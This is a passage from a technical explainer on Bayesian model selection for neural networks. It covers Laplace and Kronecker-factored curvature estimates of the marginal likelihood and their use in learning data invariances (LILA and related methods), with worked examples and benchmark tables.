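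For a network with one weight θ, output θ², a target of 1 and noise variance 1, the true curvature of the negative log likelihood is 6θ² − 2, and the GGN value is 4θ². At θ = 0.5, the true curvature is −0.5 and the GGN value is 1. At θ = 1, both equal 4 because the prediction is perfect, and the two agree whenever the errors are zero.

The GGN is also the exact Hessian of a different model, the linearised network

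f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ*) + J(x)(θ − θ*),

which follows the original network's outputs as a straight line in the weights. Its second derivatives with respect to the weights are zero, so the part that the GGN drops vanishes. Immer and colleagues, in their 2022 paper on learning invariances, therefore treat the estimate as a Laplace approximation for the linearised model. With Gaussian noise, the Laplace step is exact for that model, and only the linearisation introduces an error. For classification the Laplace step tends to work well with large amounts of data. The linearisation itself becomes exact in the limit of infinitely wide networks. The accuracy for an ordinary network lies somewhere short of these limits, and they acknowledge that it is difficult to verify.

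### Why invariance shrinks the determinant

The GGN helps explain why the estimate is higher for an invariant network than for one that fits equally well but lacks the invariance. Immer and colleagues give the argument for two inputs x₁ and x₂ on the same orbit, such as one image at two angles.

If the network averages its output uniformly over the orbit, its outputs for x₁ and x₂ are equal for every setting of the weights θ, so their Jacobians with respect to θ, J₁ and J₂, are identical. In a network without the invariance, the Jacobians can point in different directions in weight space.

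The link from Jacobians to the determinant is an identity from matrix algebra. Take a single output, noise variance 1 and prior precision 1, and stack the two Jacobians as the rows of a matrix J. Then

|H| = |JᵀJ + I| = |JJᵀ + I|.

The matrix on the left is P by P, and the one on the right is only 2 by 2. Working it out gives

|H| = 1 + ‖J₁‖² + ‖J₂‖² + (1 − cos²φ) ‖J₁‖² ‖J₂‖²,

where φ is the angle between the Jacobians. For fixed lengths, the determinant is smallest when they are parallel and largest when they are perpendicular.

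If both Jacobians have length 1, the determinant is 3 for the invariant network and 4 for a network with perpendicular Jacobians. The penalty ½ log|H| is 0.55 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. At an angle of 45 degrees, as a softly invariant network might have, it is 0.63. The gap widens quickly when more inputs share the orbit:

| Inputs on one orbit | Penalty, parallel Jacobians | Penalty, perpendicular Jacobians |
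|---|---|---|
| 2 | ½ ln 3 = 0.55 | ½ ln 4 = 0.69 |
| 10 | ½ ln 11 = 1.20 | ½ ln 1,024 = 3.47 |
| 100 | ½ ln 101 = 2.31 | 50 ln 2 = 34.66 |

Each new input adds another 0.35 to the penalty when the Jacobians are perpendicular, because it constrains a new direction in weight space. If the Jacobians are parallel, all the inputs constrain the same direction, so each adds less than the one before.

The linearised network is a Gaussian process whose covariance between two inputs is J₁J₂ᵀ/δ, so the earlier example with the targets (1, 1) and (1, −1) is a special case. Unit Jacobians and noise variance 0.1 give the same determinants as that example, 0.21 for the invariant model, whose Jacobians are parallel, and 1.21 for the free model, whose Jacobians are perpendicular. These determinants do not depend on the targets, so only the fit term can penalise a wrong invariance in this example.

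The argument assumes that the inputs lie on exactly the same orbit and that the augmentation distribution is uniform over it, but real images rarely include exact rotated copies of one another. It also assumes that the Jacobians keep the same length. In practice averaging changes their length, because the Jacobian of an averaged network is the average of the Jacobians at the copies. For example, the average of two perpendicular Jacobians of length 1 has length 0.71, which reduces the determinant from 4 to 2, rather than to the 3 that the change in angle alone would give. Shorter Jacobians also make the prior term worse, because the weights must move further from zero to produce the same output.

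### Two small matrices per layer

The GGN has as many entries as the Hessian. The identity that replaced the P by P matrix with a smaller one helps only when there are few training examples, since the smaller matrix has one row for every output on every training example. MNIST has 60,000 training images and ten classes, so the smaller matrix would have 600,000 rows.

The 2021 paper by Immer and colleagues relies mainly on the Kronecker-factored approximation (KFAC), which other researchers had developed to speed up training. The first step in KFAC is to drop the curvature between weights in different layers, which leaves one block of the GGN per layer. A fully connected layer with D inputs and G outputs has DG weights, so its block has D²G² entries.

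For a single training example this block has a simple structure. Let a be the vector of D inputs to the layer and g the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the layer's G outputs. The example's block is then exactly

(a aᵀ) ⊗ (g Λ gᵀ).

The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of the first matrix by a full copy of the second. Summed over N examples, the block no longer has this form. KFAC restores it by summing each factor separately:

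block ≈ (1/N) A ⊗ B, where A = Σₙ aₙaₙᵀ and B = Σₙ gₙΛₙgₙᵀ.

The program stores only A, which has D² entries, and B, which has G². For a layer that connects the 784 pixels of an MNIST image to 1,024 neurons, that is 1.7 million numbers instead of 640 billion.

KFAC's approximation is accurate when the size of a layer's inputs is unrelated to the size of the derivatives across examples. Consider one weight and two examples, with squared inputs aₙ² of 4 and 0. If the squared derivatives gₙ² are also 4 and 0, the true sum of aₙ²gₙ² is 16. If they are 0 and 4, the true sum is 0. KFAC gives 8 in both cases. For a linear model with Gaussian noise, the derivatives are the same for every example, so KFAC is exact.

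The determinant also becomes cheap. The eigenvalues of A ⊗ B are all the products of an eigenvalue of A with one of B, and adding the prior raises each by δ. Absorbing the factor 1/N into A, the log determinant of a layer's block is

Σᵢ Σⱼ log(αᵢβⱼ + δ),

where αᵢ and βⱼ are the eigenvalues of A and B. Finding them takes about D³ + G³ steps, against D³G³ for the full block. Once the program has the eigenvalues, it can evaluate the sum for a new δ almost for free.

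Earlier uses of KFAC in Laplace approximations added √δ to each factor separately, a shortcut called damping that distorts the determinant. For example, if A has eigenvalues 3 and 1, B has eigenvalues 2 and 0, and δ = 1, the correct determinant is 7 × 1 × 3 × 1 = 21, but the damped version gives 576. When Immer and colleagues added damping to their method, test accuracy fell from 89.83% to 84.12% for a fully connected network on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, and from 80.46% to 76.38% for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

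Immer and colleagues also tried approximations that take less compute. The diagonal approximation keeps only the diagonal entries of the curvature matrix. The empirical Fisher uses the gradient of each example's log likelihood in place of the Jacobian, so the compute it needs does not grow with the number of classes. They found diagonal approximations adequate for setting the prior precision, especially in convolutional networks, although MacKay had thought them "no good". The same approximations were too crude for learning invariances.

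### Setting hyperparameters during training

MacKay's formula requires weights at a maximum of L, which would mean training to convergence before each adjustment of the hyperparameters. The algorithm of 2021 adjusts both together. It repeats these steps:

1. Train the weights for several epochs (full passes over the training data) by maximising L with the current hyperparameters. In the large experiments this took 5 to 10 epochs.
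2. Pass over the training data once more to compute the curvature and the estimate.
3. Take about 100 gradient steps on the hyperparameters to increase the estimate, reusing the stored eigenvalues.

The hyperparameters are a separate prior precision for each group of weights and, in regression, the variance of the noise. A ResNet can have about 400 hyperparameters. With KFAC and a hyperparameter update every ten epochs, training took about twice as long as usual. Cross-validation could have tried only two settings in that time.

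The current weights are not at a maximum during training, so the Taylor expansion should include a gradient term. If G is the gradient of L, that term adds ½ GᵀH⁻¹G to the estimate. Immer and colleagues tried including it and found that it did not help. They suspect this is because the correction moves the centre of the Gaussian by a full Newton step, which usually makes neural network training diverge. They drop the term and treat the current weights as if they were θ*. This has no theoretical guarantee, so its justification is empirical.

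In a toy regression problem, the algorithm started from three different prior precisions and reached the same optimum as a grid search. In a toy classification problem with 265 points, a network with weak regularisation reached almost 100% accuracy on the training data but 86% on test data. The algorithm raised test accuracy to 89%, and the estimated marginal likelihood was higher for the resulting network.

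Researchers can also use the estimate after training to compare models that differ in discrete ways, such as their architecture. The software library *laplax* still provides the estimate for this purpose, and the paper *laplax* (2025) cites the 2021 paper for choosing hyperparameters by maximising the estimate.

### What the estimate selected

The first large test used eight small regression datasets and a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons. Immer and colleagues compared their networks with earlier results that had used validation data to choose the hyperparameters. Their networks matched or beat the best earlier result on six of the eight datasets, measured by the probability assigned to the test data. They fell furthest short on the smallest dataset, yacht, where the negative test log likelihood (lower is better) was 5.89 with the full GGN and 1.48 with KFAC, compared with 1.01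 for the best earlier result.

The image experiments used KFAC and compared test accuracies with baselines tuned by cross-validation, except for the ResNet-20, whose baseline used published settings. The last column is the estimated log marginal likelihood divided by the number of training examples.

| Dataset | Network | Baseline accuracy | Accuracy with the algorithm | Log marginal likelihood per example |
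|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | fully connected | 98.22% | 98.38% | −0.158 |
| MNIST | convolutional | 99.40% | 99.46% | −0.064 |
| FashionMNIST | fully connected | 88.09% | 89.83% | −0.468 |
| FashionMNIST | convolutional | 91.39% | 92.06% | −0.401 |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional | 77.41% | 80.46% | −0.967 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 83.73% | 86.11% | −0.717 |

The algorithm had the higher accuracy in every row, and on each dataset the architecture with the higher estimate was also more accurate. When the ResNet was trained with data augmentation, the gain in accuracy disappeared, with the baseline at 91.38% and the algorithm at 91.26%. Augmentation also fits awkwardly into the formula, because random copies of an image are not independent data points. Immer and colleagues multiplied the likelihood by five to account for the copies, but this correction does not follow from the marginal likelihood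 itself.

They then ranked about 40 architectures on each of three datasets, using the diagonal empirical Fisher because it needed the least computation. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the rank correlation between the estimate and test accuracy was 97%. The CIFAR-100 model with the highest estimate had 10.5 million weights and was also the most accurate, at 74.16%. The estimate did not simply favour small networks. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10 without augmentation, a ResNet-110 had more than six times as many weights as a ResNet-20, but its estimate per example was only slightly lower, at −0.937 compared with −0.876.

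On FashionMNIST, the rank correlation between the marginal likelihood estimate and accuracy was 69%. A convolutional network with 2,296 weights and 89.78% accuracy had the highest estimate, while the most accurate network had 1.6 million weights and reached 93.40%. Choosing by the estimate would have meant accuracy 3.6 percentage points below the best. The model with the highest estimate can therefore be a poor choice even when the rank correlation across very different models is high.

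In the FashionMNIST ranking, every convolutional network had a higher estimate than every fully connected one, even when their accuracies were nearly equal. For example, a convolutional network with 748 weights scored −0.421 at 85.94% accuracy, while a fully connected network with 3.2 million weights scored −0.740 at 85.35%. Convolution builds in translation equivariance, so this result would be expected if the estimate detected a useful symmetry. But convolutional layers also restrict each neuron to a small window of the image, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

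Choosing between finished architectures is also a much coarser task than learning how much rotation invariance suits a dataset. The algorithm adjusts only hyperparameters such as the prior precision, which add to or scale the curvature. Updating the invariance parameters η changes the Jacobians, so the stored eigenvalues are invalid after one step.

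## How does a network learn its invariances by gradient descent on the Laplace estimate?

Immer and colleagues solved this problem in 2022 with LILA, whose name stands for learning invariances using Laplace approximations. LILA adjusts η by gradient descent while the network trains, and it needs no validation data. For a network that averages its outputs over transformed copies of the input, the Laplace estimate is

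log p(y | η) ≈ Σₙ log p(yₙ | f̂(xₙ; θ*, η)) − ½ δ‖θ*‖² − ½ log|H(η)/δ|.

The invariance parameters η appear in both the fit term and the determinant. The fit term is a sum over images, so a random batch gives an estimate of its gradient, as in ordinary training. Most of the difficulty comes from the determinant, which combines all the images in one matrix.

### From η to a transformed image

The program makes each copy of an image with the matrix exp(Σᵢ εᵢηᵢGᵢ), which acts on a pixel's position written as (x, y, 1). The extra 1 lets the matrix shift a point as well as turn or stretch it. The table shows what each generator Gᵢ does when the other parameters are zero.

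| Parameter | Non-zero entries of the generator | Effect of exp(εηG) |
|---|---|---|
| η₁, horizontal shift | 1 in row 1, column 3 | moves x by εη |
| η₂, vertical shift | 1 in row 2, column 3 | moves y by εη |
| η₃, rotation | −1 in row 1, column 2; 1 in row 2, column 1 | rotates by εη radians |
| η₄, horizontal scaling | 1 in row 1, column 1 | multiplies x by e^(εη) |
| η₅, vertical scaling | 1 in row 2, column 2 | multiplies y by e^(εη) |
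| η₆, shear | 1 in row 1, column 2 and in row 2, column 1 | stretches one diagonal and squeezes the other |

A rotation parameter of π/2 allows turns of up to 90 degrees either way, and a scaling parameter of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) allows scaling from half to double the original size.

For each pixel in the copy, the program applies the inverse matrix to find the matching position in the original. That position usually falls between pixels, so the program blends the nearest ones. Suppose a copy shifts a row of pixels to the right by 0.7. Position 3 in the copy then matches position 2.3 in the original. If pixels 2 and 3 have the values 0.4 and 0.9, the new value is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.55. A shift of 0.8 would give 0.50, so the value falls at a rate of 0.5 per pixel of shift. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients in neural networks, uses this slope to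 find the gradient with respect to η.

LILA draws the six random numbers εᵢ independently, which limits the distributions it can learn. When Immer and colleagues scaled the width and height of CIFAR-10 images by the same factor, the network sometimes learned invariance to shifts instead of scaling. Independent draws for width and height produce many distorted images that this dataset does not contain. Immer and colleagues suggest that a distribution with correlated parameters might help.

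### Averaging outputs instead of losses

Ordinary data augmentation averages the training loss over transformed copies of an image, whereas LILA averages the network's outputs over the copies and then computes the loss once. In a Bayesian model, the likelihood's probabilities for all possible labels of an image must add up to one. Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021) explain in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* that they generally don't when the loss is averaged.

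Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 for one copy of an image and 0.5 for another. Averaging the log probabilities and converting back gives √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.67 for the correct class and √(0.1 × 0.5) = 0.22 for the other, which add up to only 0.89 rather than 1. Averaging the output scores before converting them to probabilities gives 0.75 and 0.25, and averaging the probabilities gives 0.70 and 0.30. The last two methods both give valid models, and LILA averages the scores.

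The missing probability, 0.11 here, grows as the predictions for the copies differ more, so it depends on the image, the weights and η. A comparison between two values of η would therefore partly measure how much probability is missing under each. The missing probability would be harmless if it were the same for every image and every η.

Averaging the loss also removes the reward for invariance from the determinant. In the earlier example of two inputs with perpendicular Jacobians, averaging the outputs reduced the determinant from 4 to 2. Averaging the loss instead averages the curvature of the separate copies, so each input constrains both directions in weight space and the determinant is 4, as it was without averaging.

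Another possibility is to count every copy as a new data point. Nabarro and colleagues object that a person labelled only the original image, so the labels of the copies are not independent evidence. There is also no correct number of copies to count. A continuous range of rotations contains infinitely many, and counting them all would make the prior irrelevant. In *Optimizing Data Augmentation through Bayesian Model Selection*, Matymov, Tran and colleagues (2025) calculate that counting K copies per image shrinks the posterior variance by a factor of about K, if the posterior is roughly Gaussian. The model's uncertainty about its predictions is then too small by a factor of about √K.

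### What random copies do to the fit term

When the set of transformations is small, such as four quarter turns, a program can average over all of them. For continuous transformations, it has to average over S randomly transformed copies of the input. The sampled average score matches the true one in expectation, and the log probability of a label is a concave function of the scores, so by Jensen's inequality the sampled fit term is, on average, a lower bound on the exact one.

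In the two-class example, let the two copies be equally likely. The exact log probability of the correct label is −0.288. The average result from random draws approaches it as S grows:

| Copies drawn (S) | Average log probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.399 |
| 2 | −0.343 |
| 20 | −0.293 |
| exact average | −0.288 |

With one copy, the result is exactly the averaged loss. Nabarro and colleagues point out that averaging scores, probabilities or losses then makes no difference. The shortfall is larger when the copies disagree more, which usually happens as η grows, so too few copies bias the choice towards weak invariance. Jensen's inequality applies only to the fit term. The determinant uses the same random copies but has no similar guarantee.

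### The curvature of an averaged network

The averaged network's Jacobian is the average of the Jacobians at the S copies. For one copy, a layer's Jacobian is the Kronecker product a ⊗ g of the layer's inputs a and output derivatives g. A sum of such products is generally not a Kronecker product, so KFAC's two small matrices per layer no longer capture it.

LILA replaces the average of the products with the product of the averages:

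(1/S) Σₛ aₛ ⊗ gₛ ≈ ( (1/S) Σₛ aₛ ) ⊗ ( (1/S) Σₛ gₛ ).

KFAC then combines the images in its usual way, so the method approximates a sum of products twice, first over the copies of each image and then over the images.

Suppose a layer has one weight and an image has two copies. If a is 2 and 0 for the two copies, and g is also 2 and 0, the true average of a × g is 2. If g is 0 and 2 instead, the true average is 0. The approximation multiplies the average of a by the average of g, which gives 1 in both cases. It is exact for linear models and for the last layer, where g is the same for every copy. For the other layers, Immer and colleagues have no bound on the error and justify the approximation by the invariances it recovers. On transformed MNIST digits, the learned parameters came close to the ranges used to transform the digits.

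The approximation also saves computation because the program averages the vectors a and g over the copies first, then computes the outer products only once per image. For a layer with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs, ten classes and 20 copies, the outer products take about 11 million operations per image and the averaging adds about 0.2 million, ignoring constant factors. A diagonal approximation without this shortcut needs every weight's derivative for each copy and class, or about 200 million operations. KFAC is also more accurate than the diagonal approximation here. The network still has to process all 20 copies.

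### Differentiating the determinant in batches

Differentiating the log determinant directly can take terabytes of memory, because the program has to keep the intermediate results for the whole training set until it has computed the determinant.

LILA instead uses the identity

∂/∂η log|H| = Σₙ trace( H⁻¹ ∂Hₙ/∂η ),

where Hₙ is the contribution of image n to the curvature matrix H. The trace multiplies each entry of H⁻¹ by the matching derivative and adds up the results. H⁻¹ depends on all the images, but once the program has computed it, the rest is a sum over images.

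For example, let H be a single number, H = 1 + η² + 3η, where the first image contributes η² and the second 3η. At η = 1, H is 5 and the derivative of its logarithm is (2 + 3)/5 = 1. The program can first add up H without tracking derivatives, then process the images one at a time, which gives 2/5 for the first and 3/5 for the second.

The program therefore goes through the data twice. On the first pass it computes H and inverts it, and on the second it computes derivatives one batch at a time, holding H⁻¹ fixed. Combining the fixed numbers with the derivatives is a vector-Jacobian product, the basic operation of backpropagation. Memory use now depends on the batch size instead of the dataset size, and falls from terabytes to gigabytes in the larger experiments. The second pass can also use a random subset of images, because the scaled-up sum over a subset equals the full sum on average.

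With KFAC, even H⁻¹ for a single layer would be too large to store. But the layer's log determinant depends only on δ and the eigenvalues αᵢ and βⱼ of its two small matrices A and B. The derivative of αᵢ is vᵢᵀ (∂A/∂η) vᵢ, where vᵢ is the matching eigenvector. A's part of the gradient is therefore

trace( W ∂A/∂η ), with W = Σᵢ cᵢ vᵢvᵢᵀ and cᵢ = Σⱼ βⱼ / (αᵢβⱼ + δ).

W is only as large as A, and computing it takes one eigendecomposition per matrix. B's part has the same form.

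These gradients are computed with the weights held fixed, ignoring how the weights respond to η. This introduces no error in the gradient of the fit and prior terms at a maximum of the training objective, because a small change in the weights does not affect their sum to first order. It can affect the determinant, however, and LILA leaves that effect out.

### The training loop and its cost

LILA starts with η = 0, so every copy is identical to the original image. It leaves η there for the first 10 epochs, during which the network trains without any added invariance. After that, each epoch has these steps:

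1. Train the weights on the averaged outputs, with weight decay set by the current prior precisions.
2. Go through the training data to compute the outputs and the KFAC matrices, without tracking derivatives.
3. Update the prior precision of each layer, as in the 2021 algorithm.
4. Compute the fixed matrices W from the eigenvalues and eigenvectors.
5. Go through images in batches to add up the gradients of the fit term and the determinant, and update η.

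Learning starts at η = 0, where the slope of the exact objective is zero because η and −η describe the same distribution of copies. The randomness of the drawn copies has to move η away from zero.

On CIFAR-10, Immer and colleagues trained for 200 epochs with 20 copies per image, and used 5,000 of the 50,000 images for each gradient of η. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, they trained for 1,000 epochs with 31 copies. They chose ResNets without normalisation layers because these layers rescale the signals inside a network, so its output hardly depends on the size of many of its weights. A prior that penalises large weights is then no longer meaningful.

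They also measured running times on an Nvidia A30 graphics processor, with 11 copies:

| Network and dataset | Ordinary epoch | Epoch with 11 copies | One hyperparameter update | The same update with the empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.16 s | 1.9 s | 34.5 s | 14.4 s |
| Convolutional, FashionMNIST | 0.08 s | 0.5 s | 11.1 s | 7.3 s |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.06 s | 0.3 s | 12.9 s | 5.9 s |

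Averaging over copies makes a CIFAR-10 epoch about 12 times as long, and any method that does so has this slowdown. Each hyperparameter update takes a further 34.5 seconds. At these speeds, 200 epochs with an update after each of the last 190 would take almost two hours, compared with 32 seconds for ordinary training. Immer and colleagues suspect that a better implementation would narrow the gap, because in theory the update should take no longer than training with many copies.

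LILA needs too much time and memory to be practical for larger networks. It took more than 48 hours to train a Wide ResNet (a ResNet with more channels per layer) on CIFAR-10, even on a more powerful processor, the Nvidia A100. On CIFAR-100 it ran out of memory because the dataset has ten times as many classes.

### Gradients from a small group of images

LILA can compute the derivatives from a subset of images, but it needs all of them to compute H⁻¹. *Stochastic Marginal Likelihood Gradients using Neural Tangent Kernels* (Immer, van der Ouderaa et al., 2023) removes this requirement by replacing the Laplace estimate with a lower bound that is a sum over small groups of images.

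They start from the identity that exchanges H for a matrix K with one row per output and training image, here in its general form:

|H/δ| = |K + I|, where K = J Jᵀ Λ / δ.

The matrix J Jᵀ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how similarly two inputs respond to a change in the weights. Now divide the images into M groups, and set every entry of K that links images in different groups to zero. By Fischer's inequality, a result from 1908, the determinant can only grow or stay the same. The penalty for complexity is then too large or correct, but never too small, so

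log p(y | η) ≥ fit and prior terms − ½ Σₘ log|Kₘ + I|,

where the left side stands for the linearised Laplace estimate and Kₘ contains only the entries for group m. The program can pick one group at random, compute its log determinant and multiply by M. The result is an unbiased estimate of the sum, and its gradient needs only the images in that group. Simply computing the original determinant from a few images would leave out curvature and overestimate the marginal likelihood by an unknown amount.

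However, the bound leaves out similarities between images in different groups, and these similarities favor an invariant network. The table shows the earlier example of ten inputs on one orbit, split into smaller groups.

| Images per group | Penalty, parallel Jacobians | Penalty, perpendicular Jacobians |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.20 | 3.47 |
| 5 | 1.79 | 3.47 |
| 2 | 2.75 | 3.47 |
| 1 | 3.47 | 3.47 |

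The bound still clearly favours the invariant network with five images per group, but the advantage disappears with one. In the tests on rotated MNIST digits, the network also failed to learn the invariance when the groups were very small.

Immer and colleagues reduced the computation per group by separating the classes as well, so that each group covers only one of the network's outputs. With ten classes, K then has a tenth as many rows and columns. On 1,000 rotated digits, the bound was almost as tight as before, and groups of 2% of the images were enough to learn the rotation. Grouping images by label made no significant difference to learning invariances.

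The same algebra works in reverse, from K to the weights, so a program can also apply KFAC to a single group. The Wide ResNet benchmark compared these options. Times are relative to the full method's time, which had to be estimated for CIFAR-100 because the full method did not fit in memory.

| Estimator | Images per gradient | Class outputs | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Time | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Time |
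|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KFAC (LILA) | all | all | 93.2% | 100% | out of memory | – |
| KFAC | all | one | 93.0% | 23% | 71.7% | 10% |
| KFAC | 150 | one | 92.5% | 10% | 71.8% | 5% |
| NTK | 150 | one | 90.3% | 9% | 69.5% | 4% |

On CIFAR-10, KFAC on 150 images was ten times faster than the full method and lost 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. The NTK estimator was about as fast as KFAC but clearly less accurate, although its bound on the log marginal likelihood was slightly tighter (−0.56 per image, compared with −0.59). On CIFAR-100 the NTK bound was tighter by a larger margin (−1.19 compared with −2.22), but KFAC was still more accurate. The tightness of a bound at the end of training is therefore a poor guide to which estimator will train the better network. Immer and colleagues recommend KFAC for this reason.

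Because these gradients take less computation, it is also practical to take more steps. In a test on subsets of CIFAR-10, they used groups of 400 images and took 100 hyperparameter steps, compared with 10 for the full method. Training was still faster, and the network assigned equal or higher probability to the test labels, especially with few training images. They suggest that many rough steps help more than a few precise ones.

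The largest experiment trained a ResNet-50 with about 23 million weights on TinyImagenet, which has 100,000 images in 200 classes. The full method cannot run at this size. Even with 80 gigabytes of memory, a group could contain only 60 images for KFAC. Learning the prior precisions alone gave an accuracy of 53.0%, and learning invariances as well raised it to 58.4%. Using 60 images and one class output at a time was therefore enough to learn useful invariances, though the experiment does not show how close these were to the best ones.

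### Other ways to reduce the cost

Another approach avoids both KFAC and small groups. The log determinant of H equals the average of vᵀ log(H) v over random vectors v whose entries are 1 or −1. The Lanczos method approximates vᵀ log(H) v from repeated products of H with a vector, which can be computed without storing H. *Gradients of Functions of Large Matrices* (2024) shows how to differentiate this approximation. On an image network pretrained on ImageNet, using 50 such products took 950 seconds and led to a log marginal likelihood of −192,757, while a diagonal approximation reached only −876,444 in 4,314 seconds. But the experiment tuned only a single prior precision. Learning η would also require differentiating the products through the transformed copies.

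Matymov and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, dropped the Laplace approximation altogether. Their method, OPTIMA, maximises a variational lower bound like the one that van der Wilk and colleagues used for Gaussian processes. It places a prior on η and learns approximate distributions q for both the weights and η:

log p(y) ≥ E[ Σₙ log p(yₙ | xₙ′, θ) ] − KL[ q(θ) ‖ p(θ) ] − KL[ q(η) ‖ p(η) ],

where E averages over q and over random copies xₙ′. One copy per image is enough, so training takes hardly longer than with ordinary augmentation.

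In a test on CIFAR-10 with a pre-trained ResNet-18, OPTIMA reached 95.0% accuracy. Bayesian optimisation, which tries settings one after another, reached 93.4% and took about four times as long. OPTIMA's predicted probabilities were less reliable on ordinary test images, with an average calibration error of 0.047 compared with 0.010 for Bayesian optimisation. Both methods tuned a Mixup setting, which controls how pairs of images and their labels are blended, so the comparison does not concern a symmetry.

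The bound takes little computation, but it can penalise wide augmentation even when the exact likelihood would not. Its first term is the averaged loss, which is a valid lower bound for a model that averages probabilities, but a loose one when the transformed copies disagree. Matymov and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, the gap is at most L²σ²/2, where σ² measures the spread of the transformations and L measures how fast the log probability can change with them.

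Only the KL terms can favour a wider η. In most of their larger experiments, Matymov and colleagues treated just the last layer as Bayesian, so the KL term for the weights covered only that layer and the prior on η mattered more. A test on classifying the sentiment of sentences suggests how much the prior mattered. In this test, η was the fraction of words hidden at random during training. With a prior centred on 0.1, OPTIMA learned a fraction of 0.0625, and with a prior centred on 0.3 it learned 0.3. The accuracy was 52.4% both times, but the second setting assigned higher probability to the correct test labels, so the training data alone had not led OPTIMA to the better value.

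## When do learned invariances improve test accuracy, and by how much?

Immer and colleagues tested whether LILA's invariances improve predictions on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. Besides the original images, they made four altered versions of each dataset by applying a random transformation from a known range to every image:

- fully rotated, by any angle
- partially rotated, by up to 90 degrees either way
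- translated, by up to 8 pixels horizontally and vertically
- scaled, from half to double the size, with the same factor for width and height

The experiments compared LILA with a network that has no added invariance and with Augerino, which adds a penalty to the training loss to widen the range of transformations. All three methods used the same architectures. The network without added invariance also learned its prior precisions from the Laplace estimate, so any gain LILA has over it comes from the averaging over copies and the learned η. Each result is the mean of three runs with different random seeds.

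### Recovering known transformations

The true ranges are known, so the learned η can be compared with them. The fully connected network is the cleanest test because it has almost no symmetry built in. On the altered MNIST digits, LILA raised the parameters to about the right values for the transformation that Immer and colleagues had applied, and kept the others near zero. On the original digits it also learned some invariance to shifts, which is reasonable because small shifts do not change a digit's label.

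They also tried a problem with 200 points in a plane, whose labels stay the same under rotations of up to about 60 degrees. LILA learned a similar range. Its estimated marginal likelihood was slightly higher than that of a network given the points as angle and radius, a representation that requires knowing about the rotation in advance.

### Accuracy on small images

The table shows test accuracy for a small ResNet on the five versions of CIFAR-10.

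| Version | No invariance | Augerino | LILA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.1% | 79.0% | 84.2% |
| Fully rotated | 54.2% | 75.4% | 79.5% |
| Partially rotated | 59.9% | 74.8% | 77.7% |
| Translated | 69.7% | 73.7% | 79.2% |
| Scaled | 66.1% | 72.1% | 76.0% |

Full rotation of the images lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points for the baseline network, which had no learned invariances, and by less than 5 for LILA. LILA was 25 points more accurate than the baseline on fully rotated images and about 10 points more accurate on the original, translated and scaled ones. Translation lowered the baseline's accuracy much less than rotation did, probably because its convolutions already handle shifts.

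The gains on MNIST and FashionMNIST were smaller, partly because the plain networks were already more accurate.

| Dataset and network | Version | No invariance | Augerino | LILA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | original | 98.20% | 98.45% | 98.98% |
| MNIST, fully connected | fully rotated | 93.82% | 97.83% | 97.74% |
| MNIST, convolutional | original | 99.09% | 98.26% | 99.42% |
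| MNIST, convolutional | fully rotated | 95.97% | 99.04% | 98.83% |
| FashionMNIST, fully connected | original | 88.48% | 89.10% | 89.94% |
| FashionMNIST, fully connected | fully rotated | 77.62% | 77.76% | 87.39% |
| FashionMNIST, convolutional | original | 89.54% | 90.07% | 91.92% |
| FashionMNIST, convolutional | fully rotated | 78.69% | 85.76% | 89.45% |

Across the 25 combinations of dataset, version and network in the main comparison, LILA was always more accurate than the network without invariance. It also beat Augerino in 23 of them, losing only on fully rotated MNIST, by 0.09 and 0.21 points with the two networks. Augerino's penalty favours wide ranges, which suits that dataset because the widest possible range of rotations is the right one. In three combinations, Augerino was less accurate than the network without invariance, for example on the original MNIST digits with the convolutional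 network.

LILA's lead over Augerino also depended on the size of the network. On the original CIFAR-10 images, a half-width ResNet reached 79.3% with Augerino and 80.2% with LILA. Doubling the width raised LILA's accuracy by four points but left Augerino's almost unchanged.

A Wide ResNet, the largest network in the 2022 experiments, reached 85.2% on the original CIFAR-10 without invariance, 87.7% with Augerino and 92.0% with LILA. LILA made 46% fewer errors than the network without invariance, compared with 39% fewer for the small ResNet, so a stronger baseline did not make the learned invariances less useful. LILA reached 91.6% and ran about ten times faster when its estimate used the empirical Fisher instead of the GGN.

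Learned invariances helped more when data were scarce. With 1,000 training images from the original CIFAR-10, Augerino improved accuracy by 18 percentage points and LILA by 22, about twice LILA's gain on the full dataset. On fully rotated images, LILA needed a tenth of the training data to match the network without invariance trained on all of it.

### What the comparison leaves out

None of the image comparisons includes a network trained with hand-chosen augmentation, which most practitioners would use on CIFAR-10. In the 2021 experiments with Laplace estimates, augmentation raised the accuracy of a ResNet-20 by 7.7 points. LILA raised the accuracy of the Wide ResNet by 6.8 points. The networks differ, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that LILA helps about as much as a good standard recipe. LILA's six parameters also cannot produce mirror images, which standard recipes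 for photographs usually include. Its advantage is that nobody has to know the right augmentations in advance, which matters most for a new kind of data.

The comparison also gives the invariant networks more computation at test time, because LILA and Augerino average over many transformed copies of each test image, while the plain network sees the image once. A small synthetic experiment in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) shows how much this can matter. The inputs are points on a ring, and the label alternates around it in a pattern that repeats n times, so rotating a point by 360/n degrees leaves the label unchanged. One network averaged its outputs over all n rotated copies during both training and testing. It reached 80% accuracy in settings where a network that averaged only during training, and predicted from a single input, did not.

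When Adly let the second network average at test time too, the two networks had identical accuracy in every epoch, because they then compute the same average and minimise the same loss. A fair baseline for LILA would therefore use fixed, hand-chosen augmentation and average over as many copies at test time as LILA does.

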